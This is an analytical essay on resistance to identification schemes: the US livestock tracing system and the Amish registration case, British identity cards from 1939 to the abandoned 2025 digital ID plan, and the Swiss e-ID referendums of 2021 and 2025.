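Supporters of the system could point to slow investigations. According to the American Veterinary Medical Association's article *USDA scraps NAIS, plans to develop state-based tracing system*, officials took an average of 199 days to trace each of the 27 cases of cattle tuberculosis they investigated between October 2005 and August 2007. They never found out where a cow diagnosed with mad cow disease in 2006 had come from. During a slow search, infected animals may spread the disease, and officials may have to quarantine or kill herds that a faster search would have cleared.

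The 2009 study estimated that if the United States kept its existing arrangements, the industry could lose up to $1.32 billion a year on average over ten years, mostly because foreign buyers increasingly expected tracing. It also simulated an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease and found that producers would lose $4.5 billion less if 90% of them took part than if 30% did. Both estimates depend on scenarios, and APHIS acknowledged that nobody can predict the number or location of outbreaks. The costs are much more certain because tag prices are public.

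The study also found that the system might not be worth its cost if few farmers joined. Ranchers gain little from tagging every calf if their neighbours don't, and they benefit from a disease-free country even if they tag nothing. This is a good argument for mandatory tagging, and the dairy industry made it. *NAIS Concludes Listening Sessions* (2009), from the National Milk Producers Federation, called mandatory identification a "collective insurance policy".

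### What farmers told the government

Between April and June 2009, the new agriculture secretary, Tom Vilsack, held 15 public "listening sessions" around the country on the National Animal Identification System. More than eight in ten participants opposed the system, according to Food Safety News. They were not a representative sample. The system's coordinator, Neil Hammerschmidt, said that people with concerns about it were the best represented, according to the American Association of Swine Veterinarians.

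USDA's list of the objections included cost, confidentiality, privacy, liability and religion. The liability concern was that if meat made somebody ill, lawyers would use the tag to trace it to a farmer who had sold the animal healthy months earlier. On confidentiality, the president of the Iowa Cattlemen's Association said USDA could not guarantee that it would keep the database secret if someone filed a freedom of information request, according to Brownfield Ag News' *Confidentiality is major NAIS concern*. Freedom of information law exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, but a farmer would have to trust officials to apply the exemption. A Nebraska cattlemen's group wanted private industry to hold the data, so it objected more to USDA keeping the records than to tracing.

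Some farmers believed that registering their land would mean giving up rights to it. Registration did not change who owned a farm, but the government number stayed with the land permanently, even if the owner moved, which made the idea easier to believe. Others thought the system was unnecessary. Joaquin Contente, who had 1,700 dairy cows in California, told the Los Angeles Times that "we already have a good paper trail".

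### The Amish farmer who refused a number

A 2005 Wisconsin law required farms with livestock to register. During a 2007 outbreak of pseudorabies, a pig disease, officials found 54 unregistered farms, 44 of them owned by Amish families, according to Peaceful Societies, a university website. The law had probably already led most owners who were merely delaying to register, so many of the unregistered owners in this one area were probably refusing on principle.

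The district attorney of Clark County chose one of the Amish farmers, Emanuel Miller Jr., for a test case. The case was civil, so Miller risked a financial penalty but not a criminal record, according to CWB Radio's *Premise Registration Case Moves Forward* (2008). The Clark County Circuit Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin vs. Emanuel Miller, Jr* sets out the objections of Miller and his bishop. They believed that the farm number was the mark of the beast or led to it, and that registering would mean relying on the government for protection instead of on God. They also believed that the Amish were supposed to live apart from the modern world, and that registration would make them take part in a computer system.

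If Miller registered, his church would shun him. If he didn't, he could not buy or sell livestock or get a permit to sell milk, and he would have to give up the horses that pulled his plough and his buggy. Everyone in his community lived by farming.

The state argued that the Amish already used numbers, such as street addresses. Judge Jon Counsell answered that the number was only one part of the objection and, like the judges in Butcher's case, declined to question the belief. He agreed that Wisconsin had a compelling interest in preventing animal disease, but not that it needed Miller to register for that purpose. The state's own expert, the veterinarian Paul McGraw, admitted, "I don't do anything with the number", and could not explain why a farm number was better than an address. Livestock dealers and truckers already had to record the names and addresses of buyers and sellers, which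 the Amish willingly gave. In the 2007 outbreak, officials had used those records to find the unregistered farm that sold the infected pig.

Counsell also reasoned that no register would ever be complete, so officials would always have to go from door to door. This is less persuasive, because a list of 90% of farms would still save them many visits. Dealers' records also can't show which neighbours keep pigs that might have caught the disease other than through a sale. McGraw testified that a full register would have saved at least three days in 2007, but the judge did not believe this. The finding about the number is much harder to dispute. Wisconsin could have kept a list of names and addresses without numbers, though Miller might have refused that too, since he also objected to putting his trust in government.

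Counsell dismissed the case against Miller on March 9, 2010. The state did not appeal, but its agriculture department said the ruling covered "only that one farmer" and that other Amish farmers still had to register, according to CWB Radio's *Clark Co. Ruling Doesn't Exclude Other Amish From Premises ID* (2010). The department kept pursuing unregistered farms. That August, a court found Patrick Monchilovich guilty after he turned down an offer to register instead of paying $390, according to Wisconsin DATCP's *Premises Registration Case Retrial Ends in No-Contest Plea, Guilty Verdict*. A Vernon County couple who had ignored months of letters and calls paid nothing because they registered once they were in court, according to Wisconsin DATCP's *Vernon County farmers plead no contest to premises registration violation*.

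### Metal tags and state records

Vilsack announced the end of the national system on February 5, 2010. Its replacement would let each state decide how to trace animals within its borders and keep its own data. Federal rules would apply only to animals that crossed state lines. USDA's final rule, issued in 2013, accepted cheap metal ear tags, as well as brands and tattoos if the sending and receiving states agreed. It covered mainly breeding animals 18 months or older, dairy cattle, and cattle for rodeos and shows, leaving out most beef cattle.

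This met many of the ranchers' objections. The federal government no longer planned to register every farm, and a family whose animals never left the state had no federal duty to tag them. R-CALF USA, a ranchers' association that had fought the old system, said it was very pleased. The change helped Miller's neighbours much less, because it did not repeal Wisconsin's law. A cow that crossed a state line usually still needed a number, but a horse did not, because the 2013 rule let owners identify horses with a written description.

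The concessions made tracing harder. The head of the veterinary association, Ron DeHaven, doubted that 50 separate state programmes could produce a coordinated response to an outbreak. In 2017 USDA's animal health agency reported that people made mistakes when they copied tag numbers by hand, and that the exclusion of young beef cattle left a serious gap. Yet in 2013 the United States obtained the best international rating for mad cow disease. USDA had blamed the delay in getting that rating partly on the lack of a national identification system, so the more modest scheme was enough to achieve at least one benefit that supporters had expected from the original.

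### The return of the electronic tag

USDA tried to require electronic tags in 2019 but backed down within months after the industry protested, as Western Livestock Journal's *Legal Ledger Brief* (2020) recounted. It succeeded in 2024, and since November 5 of that year, official ear tags for the classes of cattle covered by the 2013 rule, and for similar bison, have had to be readable both by eye and by electronic scanner. The Congressional Research Service estimated that this affects 11% of the national herd.

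Part of the industry had changed its mind by then. The National Cattlemen's Beef Association had opposed a mandatory system in the 2000s, but its statement on the new rule, NCBA (2024), presented the change as a switch from one familiar kind of tag to another. R-CALF USA, other farm groups and several ranchers sued over the rule in South Dakota in October 2024. Ranchers had been free to choose between metal and electronic tags, as Food Safety News' *Cattle producers challenge mandate for electronic eartags to trace diseased animals* (2025) explained, but the 2024 rule removed that choice.

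The ranchers mainly argue that, because the rule does not require anyone to own a scanner, a rancher can still read an electronic tag by eye and copy down the number, and so pays more for the same result. R-CALF USA (2026) added that USDA could have required metal tags to be easier to read. But a market or veterinarian that later handles the cow can scan the number without mistakes, even if the rancher never buys a scanner. The ranchers are right, though, that the best-known figures for slow tracing do not settle whether electronic tags are needed. The 199-day tuberculosis searches date from a time when fewer cattle had official tags of any kind, so they are better evidence for tagging than for electronic tagging. The cow of 2003 did have a metal tag, so the 14 days it took to trace her are more relevant, but an electronic tag would have shortened only the time spent reading and copying numbers.

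A federal judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit on September 30, 2025, according to DTN's *Court* (2025). On March 5, 2026, the ranchers asked the court to strike down the rule without a trial, and the court was still considering the request when RFD-TV's *From Pasture to Plate* discussed the case later that year. Electronic tags have also spread to the border. *Electronic ID improves traceability for Mexican cattle imports* (Hoffmann, 2026) reported in October that they were giving officials more detailed records of individual animals arriving from Mexico.

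## Identity cards in Britain, from 1939 to the digital ID plan

Most American ranchers could stay off the farm register because they lost little by doing so. When Britain introduced identity cards at the start of the Second World War, officials made sure that anyone without one would have trouble getting food. Nearly everyone registered, and the cards lasted until 1952. Governments have since tried twice to introduce national identification, through a 2006 Act and a digital scheme announced in 2025, but dropped both before British citizens in general had to take part.

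### A card people needed for food

Britain had also issued identity cards in 1915, to find out how many men were available to fight. Agar recounts in *Identity cards in Britain* that ministers lost interest once they had the number, and that people left the cards in drawers. Sylvanus Vivian, the civil servant who designed the next register, wrote in 1934 that a card with too little value in itself would need "parasitic vitality". He meant that people should have to show it for as many everyday activities as possible, and he tied the card to food rationing.

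The new register began on September 29, 1939, and came to hold about 40 million entries. Each person received a folded card with their name and address, and had to produce it when they renewed their ration book. *The 1939 National Identity Card* describes how mothers in some areas left their sons off the register to keep them out of the army, then came forward when they realised the boys couldn't get ration books without registering. These mothers had a strong reason to refuse and gave in anyway, so the high registration figures aren't evidence that people were content.

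Rationing also kept the register's addresses up to date. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1951), Lord Shepherd, speaking for the Labour government, said that a young man who moved house took his ration book and identity card to the food office in his new district, which gave him a new book and sent his new address to the register. Shepherd said that without the cards these reports would stop and the register would die.

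Other departments soon found uses for an accurate list of nearly everyone's address. The 1939 law gave the register three purposes (national service, security and rationing), but Agar counts 39 government agencies using it in 1950. Post Office clerks asked for cards before paying out savings, and police officers asked motorists for them. The National Health Service paid doctors for each patient on their lists and used the registration numbers for a kind of uniqueness check, since a repeated number showed that a patient had signed up with two doctors.

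Agar calls this spread "function creep". Building a register is expensive, but letting one more department use it costs little, so each addition can look sensible on its own. Each addition also gives people another reason to keep their cards and officials another reason to keep the register. In Britain some of this was deliberate, since Vivian had wanted as many uses as possible. World's arrangements with Tinder and Zoom follow similar reasoning, although people can do without a badge on a dating profile more easily than they could do without a ration book.

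The card did little to prevent fraud. Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, told the Lords that somebody had fraudulently withdrawn money from the Post Office 84 times, although the rules required an identity card each time. Lord Llewellin, a former food minister, suspected that the rule made fraud easier, because clerks compared the names on two documents and forgot to compare the signatures. Replacing a card could also require little proof of identity. When a friend of Lord Reading, who opened the debate, lost his card, the office offered him a new one, asking only for his name and address.

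### The motorist who said no

On December 7, 1950, police constable Harold Muckle stopped Harry Willcock, the 54-year-old manager of a dry cleaning firm, who was driving through north London. According to The Independent, Willcock refused to show his identity card. Muckle gave him a form requiring him to produce the card at a police station within 48 hours, and Willcock threw the form on the pavement. Egan's *Harry Willcock* (2014) quotes his explanation: "I am a Liberal, and I am against this sort of thing". He had twice stood for Parliament as a Liberal and had served as a magistrate.

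Only a month earlier, the home secretary had defended asking drivers for their cards over parking offences. He said it helped the police avoid confusing people with the same name, and that complaints had been "few", as Hansard (1950) records. The number of complaints was a poor guide to how people felt. After the Willcock case became famous and he put down his motion against the cards, Lord Reading received letters of support from all over the country, though he did not say how many.

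Willcock argued in court that the wartime emergency was over and the law had lapsed with it. The magistrates convicted him but gave him an absolute discharge, which meant no punishment. He appealed, and seven senior judges ruled against him in *Clarence Henry Willcock v Muckle* on June 26, 1951, holding that the Act remained in force until the government formally ended it. But Goddard added that demanding the card from "all and sundry" was "wholly unreasonable" and tended to make people resent the police. Within a week the Metropolitan Police told its officers to ask for cards only when absolutely necessary, for example when they suspected a serious crime or desertion, according to Hansard (1951).

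Goddard and Willcock seem to have objected to different things. Goddard told the Lords that officials were using a temporary security law for permanent administration, and that they should ask Parliament if they wanted such powers. A new Act would have satisfied him, but probably not Willcock, whose remark at the roadside was about having to show a card at all.

Lord Chorley, who supported the government, asked what harm it did anybody to carry a card. Lord Winster replied that a chief constable had once sent an officer to take some of his property without telling him. Winster would gladly have lent it and wasn't inconvenienced, but he still thought the chief constable had attacked his liberty. His story is a good answer to the claim that only inconvenience counts. In practice, the harm fell mostly on people unlike Chorley. Egan writes that police regularly rounded up young women in London's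 West End who could not prove their identity, and that Gypsies were especially vulnerable to harassment because officials assumed anyone without a card was a deserter or a criminal.

The Lords passed Reading's motion, which called the cards "unnecessary and oppressive". Willcock destroyed his card in front of press photographers, and his supporters launched a petition in Hyde Park that August. But the campaign faded, and the parties hardly mentioned identity cards in that autumn's election, which the Conservatives won. On February 21, 1952, the health minister, Harry Crookshank, announced that people no longer had to carry the cards. He put the savings at 1,500 staff and £500,000, according to Hansard (1952).

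Opponents of the digital ID plan have since remembered the abolition of identity cards as a victory for principle. TheyWorkForYou's *Digital ID* (2025) reproduces a parliamentary motion declaring that Britain abolished the cards because of a widespread feeling that they were at odds with British values. Many people did feel this, including some Labour peers, although Egan credits only Liberals with objecting on grounds of liberty. Cost also mattered. Agar reports that after the Willcock case, civil servants reviewed the register and found that it cost £800,000 a year and saved at most £722,000. He thinks the judges' criticism and the gradual end of rationing together made the system unsustainable. Willcock's refusal clearly changed how the police behaved, but how much it contributed to the abolition is harder to measure.

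Crookshank kept the registration numbers for the health service after the card was abolished, and warned that patients who could not give theirs might have difficulty getting treatment. In Hansard's *National registration numbers*, one member of Parliament complained that many people had thrown the number away with the card.

### A pledge to refuse

Tony Blair's Labour government proposed a new identity card scheme in 2003. It would be voluntary at first and become compulsory "if the conditions were right", according to *National Identity Card*. The Identity Cards Act became law on March 30, 2006. It set up a National Identity Register to hold each registered person's details, photograph and fingerprints. Employers and banks could use the register to check a person's identity.

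The government kept changing its reasons for the scheme. Agar lists underage drinking, then identity theft, illegal working and benefit fraud, and later terrorism. This made the scheme hard to judge, because a card that stops people from claiming benefits under two names may not stop a terrorist who uses his real name.

Its cost was also in dispute. *The identity project*, a London School of Economics report by Davies, Hosein and Whitley, estimated it at between £10.6 billion and £19.2 billion over ten years. Boing Boing (2005) carried an announcement that described Simon Davies as chairman of NO2ID, the main campaign against the cards, so he was not a neutral observer. The government had spent £292 million by the time the scheme ended, according to *ID cards consigned to history by coalition government's first Home Office bill*, but the full scheme never came into operation, so this does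 not show that the estimate was too high.

NO2ID began organising people to refuse identity cards before the law introducing them had passed. In June 2005 its national coordinator, Phil Booth, posted a pledge online, which Liberal Democrats' *So Close* (2005) reproduced. Signatories promised not to register and to give £10 to a legal defence fund, but only if 10,000 other people promised the same. This condition made signing safer, since a government can easily prosecute one refuser but would struggle to prosecute 10,000. The pledge reached its target in July, as The Register's *No2ID pledge reaches 10,000 signature goal* (2005) reported, and had more than 11,300 signatures by October.

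In late 2007 NO2ID asked its supporters to also promise to refuse any document or service that would put them on the register (Barnett, 2007, *How do we say No to ID cards?*). This could have meant giving up far more than £10, depending on which services the government linked to the register.

Nobody found out how many would have kept their word. According to the Institute for Government, the government began with a trial at Manchester airport, which it abandoned after opposition, and a limited offer to young people. By 2010 only 15,000 cards were in circulation, about 3,000 of them free, according to a minister in Parallel Parliament's *Identity Documents Bill Debate* (2010), who took this as a sign that the scheme was unpopular. The low number is weak evidence of refusal, though, because most people had not yet had the chance to get a card and nobody needed one for daily life.

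A coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats took office in May 2010 and repealed the Act that December. In February 2011 officials wiped and shredded about 500 hard disks and 100 backup tapes that held the register, according to *ID card database destroyed* (2011). This also destroyed the fingerprints on the register, whereas the Indians who burned their certificates in the Transvaal could not get their fingerprints back. The British register was easy to destroy because it was small and no ration office or health service depended on it.

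### The digital ID plan

On September 26, 2025, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a free digital ID that people would keep on their phones. It would hold a name, date of birth, photograph, and nationality or residency status. By the end of the Parliament, in 2029 at the latest, anyone starting a job would need it to prove their right to work in the UK, according to Full Fact's *Is Labour on track to introduce mandatory digital IDs* (2026). Retired people would not need it.

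The government set out its case for digital ID in its reply to a petition, UK Parliament's *Do not introduce Digital ID cards* (2025). Employers already had to check that new staff could work legally, but they could accept many kinds of document, some of them easy to forge. The government argued that a digital check would be harder to cheat and would create a record of which employers carried out checks, so officials could pursue those that didn't. People dealing with the state would also no longer have to remember several logins or send in paper documents.

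The argument about forgery holds for employers fooled by false documents, but not for those who knowingly hire people off the books and would skip any check. Better records would help catch these employers only if officials had another way of knowing they had staff.

The government also argued that the scheme would help people who have trouble proving who they are, and said that one in ten British adults had no physical photo ID. *Britain's Windrush mess revives support for ID cards*, a press article that Migration Watch UK reposted, had made a similar case after the Windrush scandal. In that scandal, the authorities treated people who had come legally from the Caribbean decades earlier as illegal immigrants because they lacked papers. With a national register, such people could have proved their legal status once instead of having to prove it to each employer and landlord.

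This argument is serious, and people who have passports can easily overlook it. But a register helps people without papers only if it accepts other evidence when they enrol. A purely digital ID can also cause trouble. The3million, a group that campaigns for EU citizens in Britain, said in its *Response to the Government's Consultation on Digital ID* (2026) that it had spent eight years raising the problems of people who hold their immigration status only in digital form and struggle to access or prove it.

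Ministers tried to avoid the grievances of 1950. They promised that not having the ID would not be a crime and that police could not demand it during a stop and search. They also said that nobody would have to get one. This was true in law, but a person who refused could have been shut out of legal employment, whereas Willcock had risked a fine.

### Three million signatures and a retreat

The petition against digital ID collected 2,984,193 signatures. It opposed "the creation of any national ID system", even a voluntary one. When Parliament debated it in December 2025, it was the fourth most signed petition in the history of the petitions website, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital ID Debate* (2025).

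Polls moved the same way. The research group More in Common found 53% of people in favour of digital ID in June 2025 and 31% just after Starmer's announcement, while opposition rose from 19% to 45%. The idea had been around for years, so the change probably had a lot to do with the compulsory element and with how unpopular Starmer already was.

In January 2026 the government dropped its plan to make new employees prove their right to work with the new digital ID, and said they could use a passport or an electronic visa instead. It still wanted every right-to-work check to be digital, and a spokesperson quoted in PublicTechnology's *Government ditches plan for mandatory digital ID in employment checks* (2026) called the existing checks a "hodge podge of paper-based systems". The change gave an alternative to people who objected to a new state credential, but not to people who objected to any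 digital check or who had neither document.

The official reasons also changed. Computer Weekly's *UK government backtracks on plans for mandatory digital ID* noted that ministers had moved from talking about illegal immigration to modern public services. Westminster Brief's *Digital ID* (2026) records that the minister in charge spoke about childcare, driving tests and pensions when the government opened a consultation in March. Under Blair, the arguments had moved the other way, from convenience towards immigration and law enforcement.

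New uses appeared before the ID existed. The consumer group Which? pointed out that the consultation suggested using it to buy alcohol, and a government reply on the UK Parliament petitions site mentioned collecting parcels and going to the cinema. These uses were optional, unlike the wartime demand for a card at the food office. In *Joint briefing on the "Do not introduce digital ID cards" parliamentary petition*, published by Statewatch, campaigners predicted that widening use would lead to data sharing with the police and turn the IDs into internal passports for people of colour. The promise about stop and search did not rule out data sharing, but nobody can test the prediction now.

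In May the Home Affairs Committee's *Mandatory to manageable* (2026) criticised the original announcement as rushed. Two months later Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister and dropped the scheme. His spokesperson said the time and resources would go where they were most needed, "such as helping with the cost of living", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026). As in 1952, the government presented the end of an identity scheme as a saving. The planned cost was £1.8 billion over three years, but SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) noted doubts about whether the money had been fully allocated.

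### How many would have refused?

In Britain, opposition to identity schemes has been much easier to count than refusal. In the 1951 debate, Lord Calverley, who knew Willcock, said that 61 people nationwide had been prosecuted for refusing to show a card. That is few beside 40 million registrations, but it leaves out anyone who would have refused if asked. Calverley had never had to show his card to the police, and he doubted that many other peers had.

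The government's own research in 2003 put support for Blair's scheme at 79%. After the Act passed, YouGov polled 1,979 people about the register for the *Daily Telegraph*. Out-Law's *Citizens will face fine rather than sign up to ID card register* reported that 39% opposed the register, and that about a fifth of these opponents said they would refuse to join even if they had to pay a small fine. Those who said they would refuse made up only 8% of the whole sample, or about 160 people.

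Out-Law's report calculated 4.8 million refusers by applying the 8% to the whole population of 60 million, including children. Among the roughly 50 million people over 16, 8% is 4 million. NO2ID's original pledge had attracted about 11,300 people, less than 0.3% of that number. The two figures are not directly comparable, since many people who would have refused had probably never heard of the pledge. But signing a pledge is much harder than telling a pollster that one would pay a fine, and keeping the pledge when the fine arrives is much harder than signing it.

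The number of people who would have refused the digital ID is even harder to estimate from the 2025 petition. Signing it took a few clicks, and many of those who signed may have been retired and would never have needed the ID. Others may have hated the idea but would still have downloaded the ID when they started a new job. The wartime mothers who registered their sons to get ration books show that people can comply when refusing would mean going without something they need.

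The opposition still mattered. The 2025 campaign helped to remove the compulsory element without anyone having to turn down a job. When early opposition succeeds, other people do not have to choose between complying and refusing, so nobody learns how many would have refused.

### What remains in late 2026

Burnham's decision ended the national scheme but not digital identification. In September 2026 the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, published lessons for future work in *Managing digital identity* (2026). According to Burt's *UK watchdog says digital identity can be built with existing foundations* (2026), the watchdog considered that digital identity could improve public services and reduce fraud, and that the government could build on what it already had.

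Government-certified private companies already offer identity checks. *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans* (Burt, 2026) reported that these checks were close to becoming mandatory, while politicians were still arguing over the design of the government's own digital wallet. According to Full Fact, Burnham reportedly still intends to introduce digital driving licences, but it is unclear whether employers will be able to accept them as proof of the right to work.

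That same month, pubs and other licensed premises in England and Wales could start accepting digital proof of age for alcohol (McConvey, 2026, *UK pubs can legally accept digital ID for age assurance*). People who signed the petition because they feared a central state register have largely got what they wanted. Those who dislike having to prove things about themselves on a phone may find that more and more optional uses are added.

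## Two Swiss votes on an electronic identity

Two days after Starmer announced his digital ID, Swiss voters narrowly approved a voluntary electronic identity, or e-ID. They had rejected a previous version four and a half years earlier. Both versions went to a national vote because opponents had collected enough signatures to force one. The two votes are the closest thing available to an experiment on whether a different design changes people's minds.

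On March 7, 2021, voters rejected the first law by 1,778,196 votes to 984,574, or 64.4%, on a turnout of 51.29%, according to Bundesrat (2021), the Swiss government's official record. On September 28, 2025, voters approved the second law by 1,384,586 votes to 1,363,362, or 50.4%, on a turnout of 49.58% (Bundesrat, 2026). The government confirmed this result only on April 30, 2026, after the Federal Supreme Court had dealt with complaints from 11 cantons about the September votes.

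### A login from a licensed company

Under the first law, a person who wanted an e-ID would have applied to a federally licensed provider. The Swiss government's *Federal Act on Electronic Identification Services (e-ID Act)* explains that the provider would pass the application to the federal authorities, who would check the person's identity and let the provider issue the e-ID. Cantons and communes could also become providers, but the public debate was about companies, especially banks and insurers.

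Supporters expected competition between providers to keep the technology up to date. *Mangelndes Vertrauen in private Lösung bringt die E-ID zum Absturz* (Frick, 2022) reports that the minister in charge, Karin Keller-Sutter, repeatedly said the e-ID was not a "digital passport" and that the state therefore did not have to issue it. Parliament added stricter data protection rules and a supervisory commission, which opponents called toothless.

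Those opponents wanted an e-ID, but from the state. The digital rights association Digitale Gesellschaft led the campaign with a group called Public Beta. In its *Referendum gegen das Bundesgesetz über elektronische Identifizierungsdienste (E-ID-Gesetz)* (2019), it asked for a true digital extension of the passport and identity card. It also feared that online shops would start asking people to log in just to see a personal discount, and would then set a different price for each customer.

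Well before the vote, the public seemed to agree that the state should issue the e-ID. Digitale Gesellschaft's *Die Schweiz braucht eine staatliche elektronische Identifizierung* (2019) cites a poll from May 2019 in which 87% wanted to get the e-ID from the state and 2% from private companies. However, this preference does not show how many people wanted an e-ID at all.

### A credential on the phone

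After the defeat, both chambers of parliament passed six identical motions for a state e-ID, submitted by all the parliamentary groups. The resulting law changed the issuer as well as other parts of the rejected scheme.

| | Rejected in 2021 | Accepted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Licensed companies, cantons or communes, after a federal identity check | The federal police office |
| Data | Central storage, with records of use at the provider | On the holder's phone, and the issuer does not learn where the holder shows it |
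| What a service may ask for | Depended on which of three security levels the use called for | Only what a law provides for or the transaction strictly needs |
| Choice | Voluntary | Voluntary and free, with physical documents still valid in person |

To get the new e-ID, a person must have a Swiss passport or identity card, a foreigner's permit or a similar document. The police office compares the applicant's face with the photograph it has on file. It may keep biometric data from an online check until five years after the e-ID expires, in case it needs to investigate fraud. The new design therefore doesn't accommodate people who object to being photographed, such as the Hutterites.

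Its main privacy feature is selective disclosure, which lets the holder reveal one fact from a credential and withhold the rest. Suppose a woman called Lena orders whisky online and the shop has to check that she is at least 18. If she sent a copy of her identity card, the shop would also learn her name and date of birth. With the e-ID, her phone shows her the shop's request, and if she agrees, it confirms only that she is old enough. The Swiss law does not prescribe a technology for this, but a common method works as follows:

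1. The issuer lists the facts about Lena, including the statement "over 18". It attaches a different random number to each fact and puts each pair through a one-way function, which turns it into a code that nobody can run backwards.
2. The issuer signs the list of codes and sends it to Lena's phone, along with the facts and the random numbers.
3. Her phone gives the shop the signed list, the statement "over 18" and the random number for that statement.
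4. The shop puts the statement and its number through the same function, finds the resulting code on the list and checks the issuer's signature.

The random numbers stop the shop from guessing the other facts. A century has only about 36,500 dates of birth, so without the random numbers the shop could compute the code for every date and find the one on Lena's list.

The signed list is as distinctive as a serial number, so two shops that receive the same list know that they have the same customer. The issuer can prevent this by giving Lena's phone many copies with different random numbers and having it use each copy once. The issuer could still recognise its copies if the shops passed them on, whereas a zero-knowledge proof would hide which credential Lena had used.

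A proof of age is also not a proof of personhood. Lena could open ten accounts with ten such proofs, because they contain no nullifier that would let the shop see it has already counted her.

### The case against the second law

Digitale Gesellschaft had the state issuer it wanted, so other groups led the opposition in 2025. According to gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse September 2025* (2025), a survey for the federal government, they included the committee Digital Integrity Switzerland, the Pirate Party, the youth wing of the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP), and the movements Friends of the Constitution and Mass-Voll. These groups collected 55,344 valid signatures. Every large party except the SVP supported the law.

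Opponents argued that companies would store a record each time someone showed them an e-ID. Keeping the credential on a phone does not prevent this, because a company can save whatever the phone sends it. The law instead limits what companies may ask for. If a company asks for too much, the authorities can put a warning in a public register, and the holder sees that warning before agreeing to share data. They can also remove the company from the register.

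Opponents also warned that companies could trace people through unique numbers in the e-ID. The government replied that phones would not send any number that could link one use to another. The law left room for the opponents' concern, because it says that the government "may" run systems to protect privacy when people show their credentials, but does not explicitly require that companies be unable to link one use to another. The government had described how it planned to build the system, but a later government could build it differently.

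Their third argument was that the e-ID would not stay voluntary, because extra charges or inconvenience could push people into using it. The law requires anyone who accepts the e-ID to accept a physical document too, but only from people who appear in person, so it does not protect customers of a bank that has no counters. The federal government promised to keep offering all its services offline. Parliament would have to change the law to make the e-ID compulsory for any purpose, and opponents could then force another vote.

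Mass-Voll went much further and predicted total mass surveillance, with the e-ID as a basis for coercive measures in a crisis.

### Who changed sides

After each vote, researchers asked more than 3,000 eligible voters whether they had taken part, how they had voted and why. The 2021 figures below come from gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse März 2021* (2021). For most of these groups, the margin of error is three to six percentage points.

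| Group | Voted yes in 2021 | Voted yes in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 5% | 72% |
| Far right | 46% | 34% |
| Supporters of the Social Democrats | 18% | 69% |
| Supporters of the SVP | 46% | 24% |
| Graduates | 32% | 67% |
| People with an apprenticeship | 38% | 38% |
| People who think digitalisation makes life simpler | 56% | 85% |
| People who think digitalisation brings social problems | 15% | 15% |

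In 2021, the first reason mentioned by 31% of no voters was data security or data protection, and for 30% it was the role of the state. Only 5% first mentioned general scepticism about digital technology. Even among yes voters, 54% agreed that issuing an e-ID should be entirely in the hands of the authorities.

In 2025, data protection was still the most common main reason for voting no, at 30%. Another 23% cited reservations about digitalisation, such as fear of hackers or a right to live offline. Indirect compulsion was the main reason for 6%, and distrust of the state for 3%. But when the researchers listed arguments to accept or reject, 77% of no voters agreed that a state e-ID carried risks of abuse and surveillance. People evidently agree with many more objections than they raise unprompted, so surveys that list reasons will make each one look more common.

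### How much the design explains

The yes share rose by almost 15 percentage points between the two votes, and most of the evidence suggests that the new design was the main reason. The gains were largest on the left, where people had objected most to private issuers. The left-wing canton of Basel-Stadt had the lowest yes share in the country in 2021, at 29.3%, and reached 56.8% in 2025. In rural Obwalden, the yes share rose only from 39.9% to 42.6%.

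The pandemic does not explain the 2021 defeat well. About a quarter of voters said it had influenced their decision, and 44% of that group voted yes, compared with 33% of the others. If their accounts are right, the pandemic slightly helped the first law. It may have hurt the second, since Mass-Voll and the Friends of the Constitution had become known for fighting Covid restrictions, but it is hard to say how many votes that changed.

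The surveys suggest that people became less comfortable with digital services over the four years between the votes. Among voters who answered the question, the share who thought digitalisation brought social problems rose from 24% to 31%. These figures come from raw counts, which the researchers had not adjusted to match the population, and the 2025 campaign may itself have made some people more sceptical. Still, they give no reason to think that the second vote succeeded because people had grown more comfortable with digital services.

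The effect of the campaigns is harder to separate from that of the design. Advertising can't explain the first result, because supporters placed about nine times as many newspaper advertisements as opponents and still lost heavily. But the Social Democrats and the Greens recommended a no in 2021 and supported the new law in 2025, and some of their voters may have changed sides because their party did. Even so, the design probably explains much of the second result, since these parties had opposed the first law in parliament because they wanted the state to issue the identity.

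The SVP moved in the opposite direction. According to Année Politique Suisse, a chronicle of Swiss politics, the party wanted a state issuer when the government first consulted on the 2021 law. It then backed the private version, but at the later vote it did not back the state version, which met its earlier demand. Support among its voters fell by almost half. The overall rise of 15 points therefore probably understates how many people the new design won over, because losses on the right offset some of the gains on the left.

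The votes can't show whether the issuer or the storage of data mattered more, because both changed between 2021 and 2025. A state e-ID with a central record of every use might have failed in 2025, and a private one that stored data only on the user's phone might have done better in 2021. The surveys do not favour either explanation, since people who voted no in 2021 mentioned data protection and the role of the state about equally often.

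### What nearly half the voters rejected

The 1,363,362 no votes, like the signatures on the British petition, don't show how many people would refuse to use the e-ID. Someone who voted against the law may still get one to open a bank account, and many yes voters may never bother to.

But the size of the no vote shows that a state issuer, free and voluntary use, and selective disclosure were not enough for a large part of the public. About half of the no voters (49%) agreed that the e-ID was free and that nobody would have to use it. They may have worried about its effect on other people, or doubted that it would stay free and voluntary. Of all voters, 61% agreed that the e-ID would lead to fewer offline services and put people who are less at ease with technology at a disadvantage, as did 49% of those who voted yes.

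Among no voters, 78% thought the e-ID was insecure and did too little for privacy. Few voters can check this themselves, so their judgment depends largely on whom they trust. In 2025, 79% of those with very high trust in the federal data protection commissioner voted yes, compared with only 16% of those with little trust. The gap was much smaller in 2021, at 47% to 22%, when trust in private providers mattered most. Replacing companies with the state seems to have reassured people who trusted public institutions and given people who distrusted them a new reason to object.

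Letting people choose between a public and a private issuer, as Adler and colleagues propose, would probably not have won over many of those who voted against the state's e-ID in 2025, because 67% of them agreed that a state solution was preferable to depending on technology companies.

### Approved but not yet available

Nobody has a working Swiss e-ID yet, so there are no enrolment figures for 2026, though people can already try its app, swiyu, with a fictitious identity. The government had planned to introduce the e-ID in mid-2026 at the earliest. On June 30, the Federal Office of Justice postponed the launch to add security measures in response to new developments in AI, according to Netzwoche's *Die E-ID kommt später als geplant* (2026). Swissinfo's *Swiss e-ID delayed to beef up security* (2026) reported that it would not arrive in 2026, and the office has not set a new date. In October,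 Inside IT's *E-ID to Go* (2026) described a proposal to start with a slimmed-down version.

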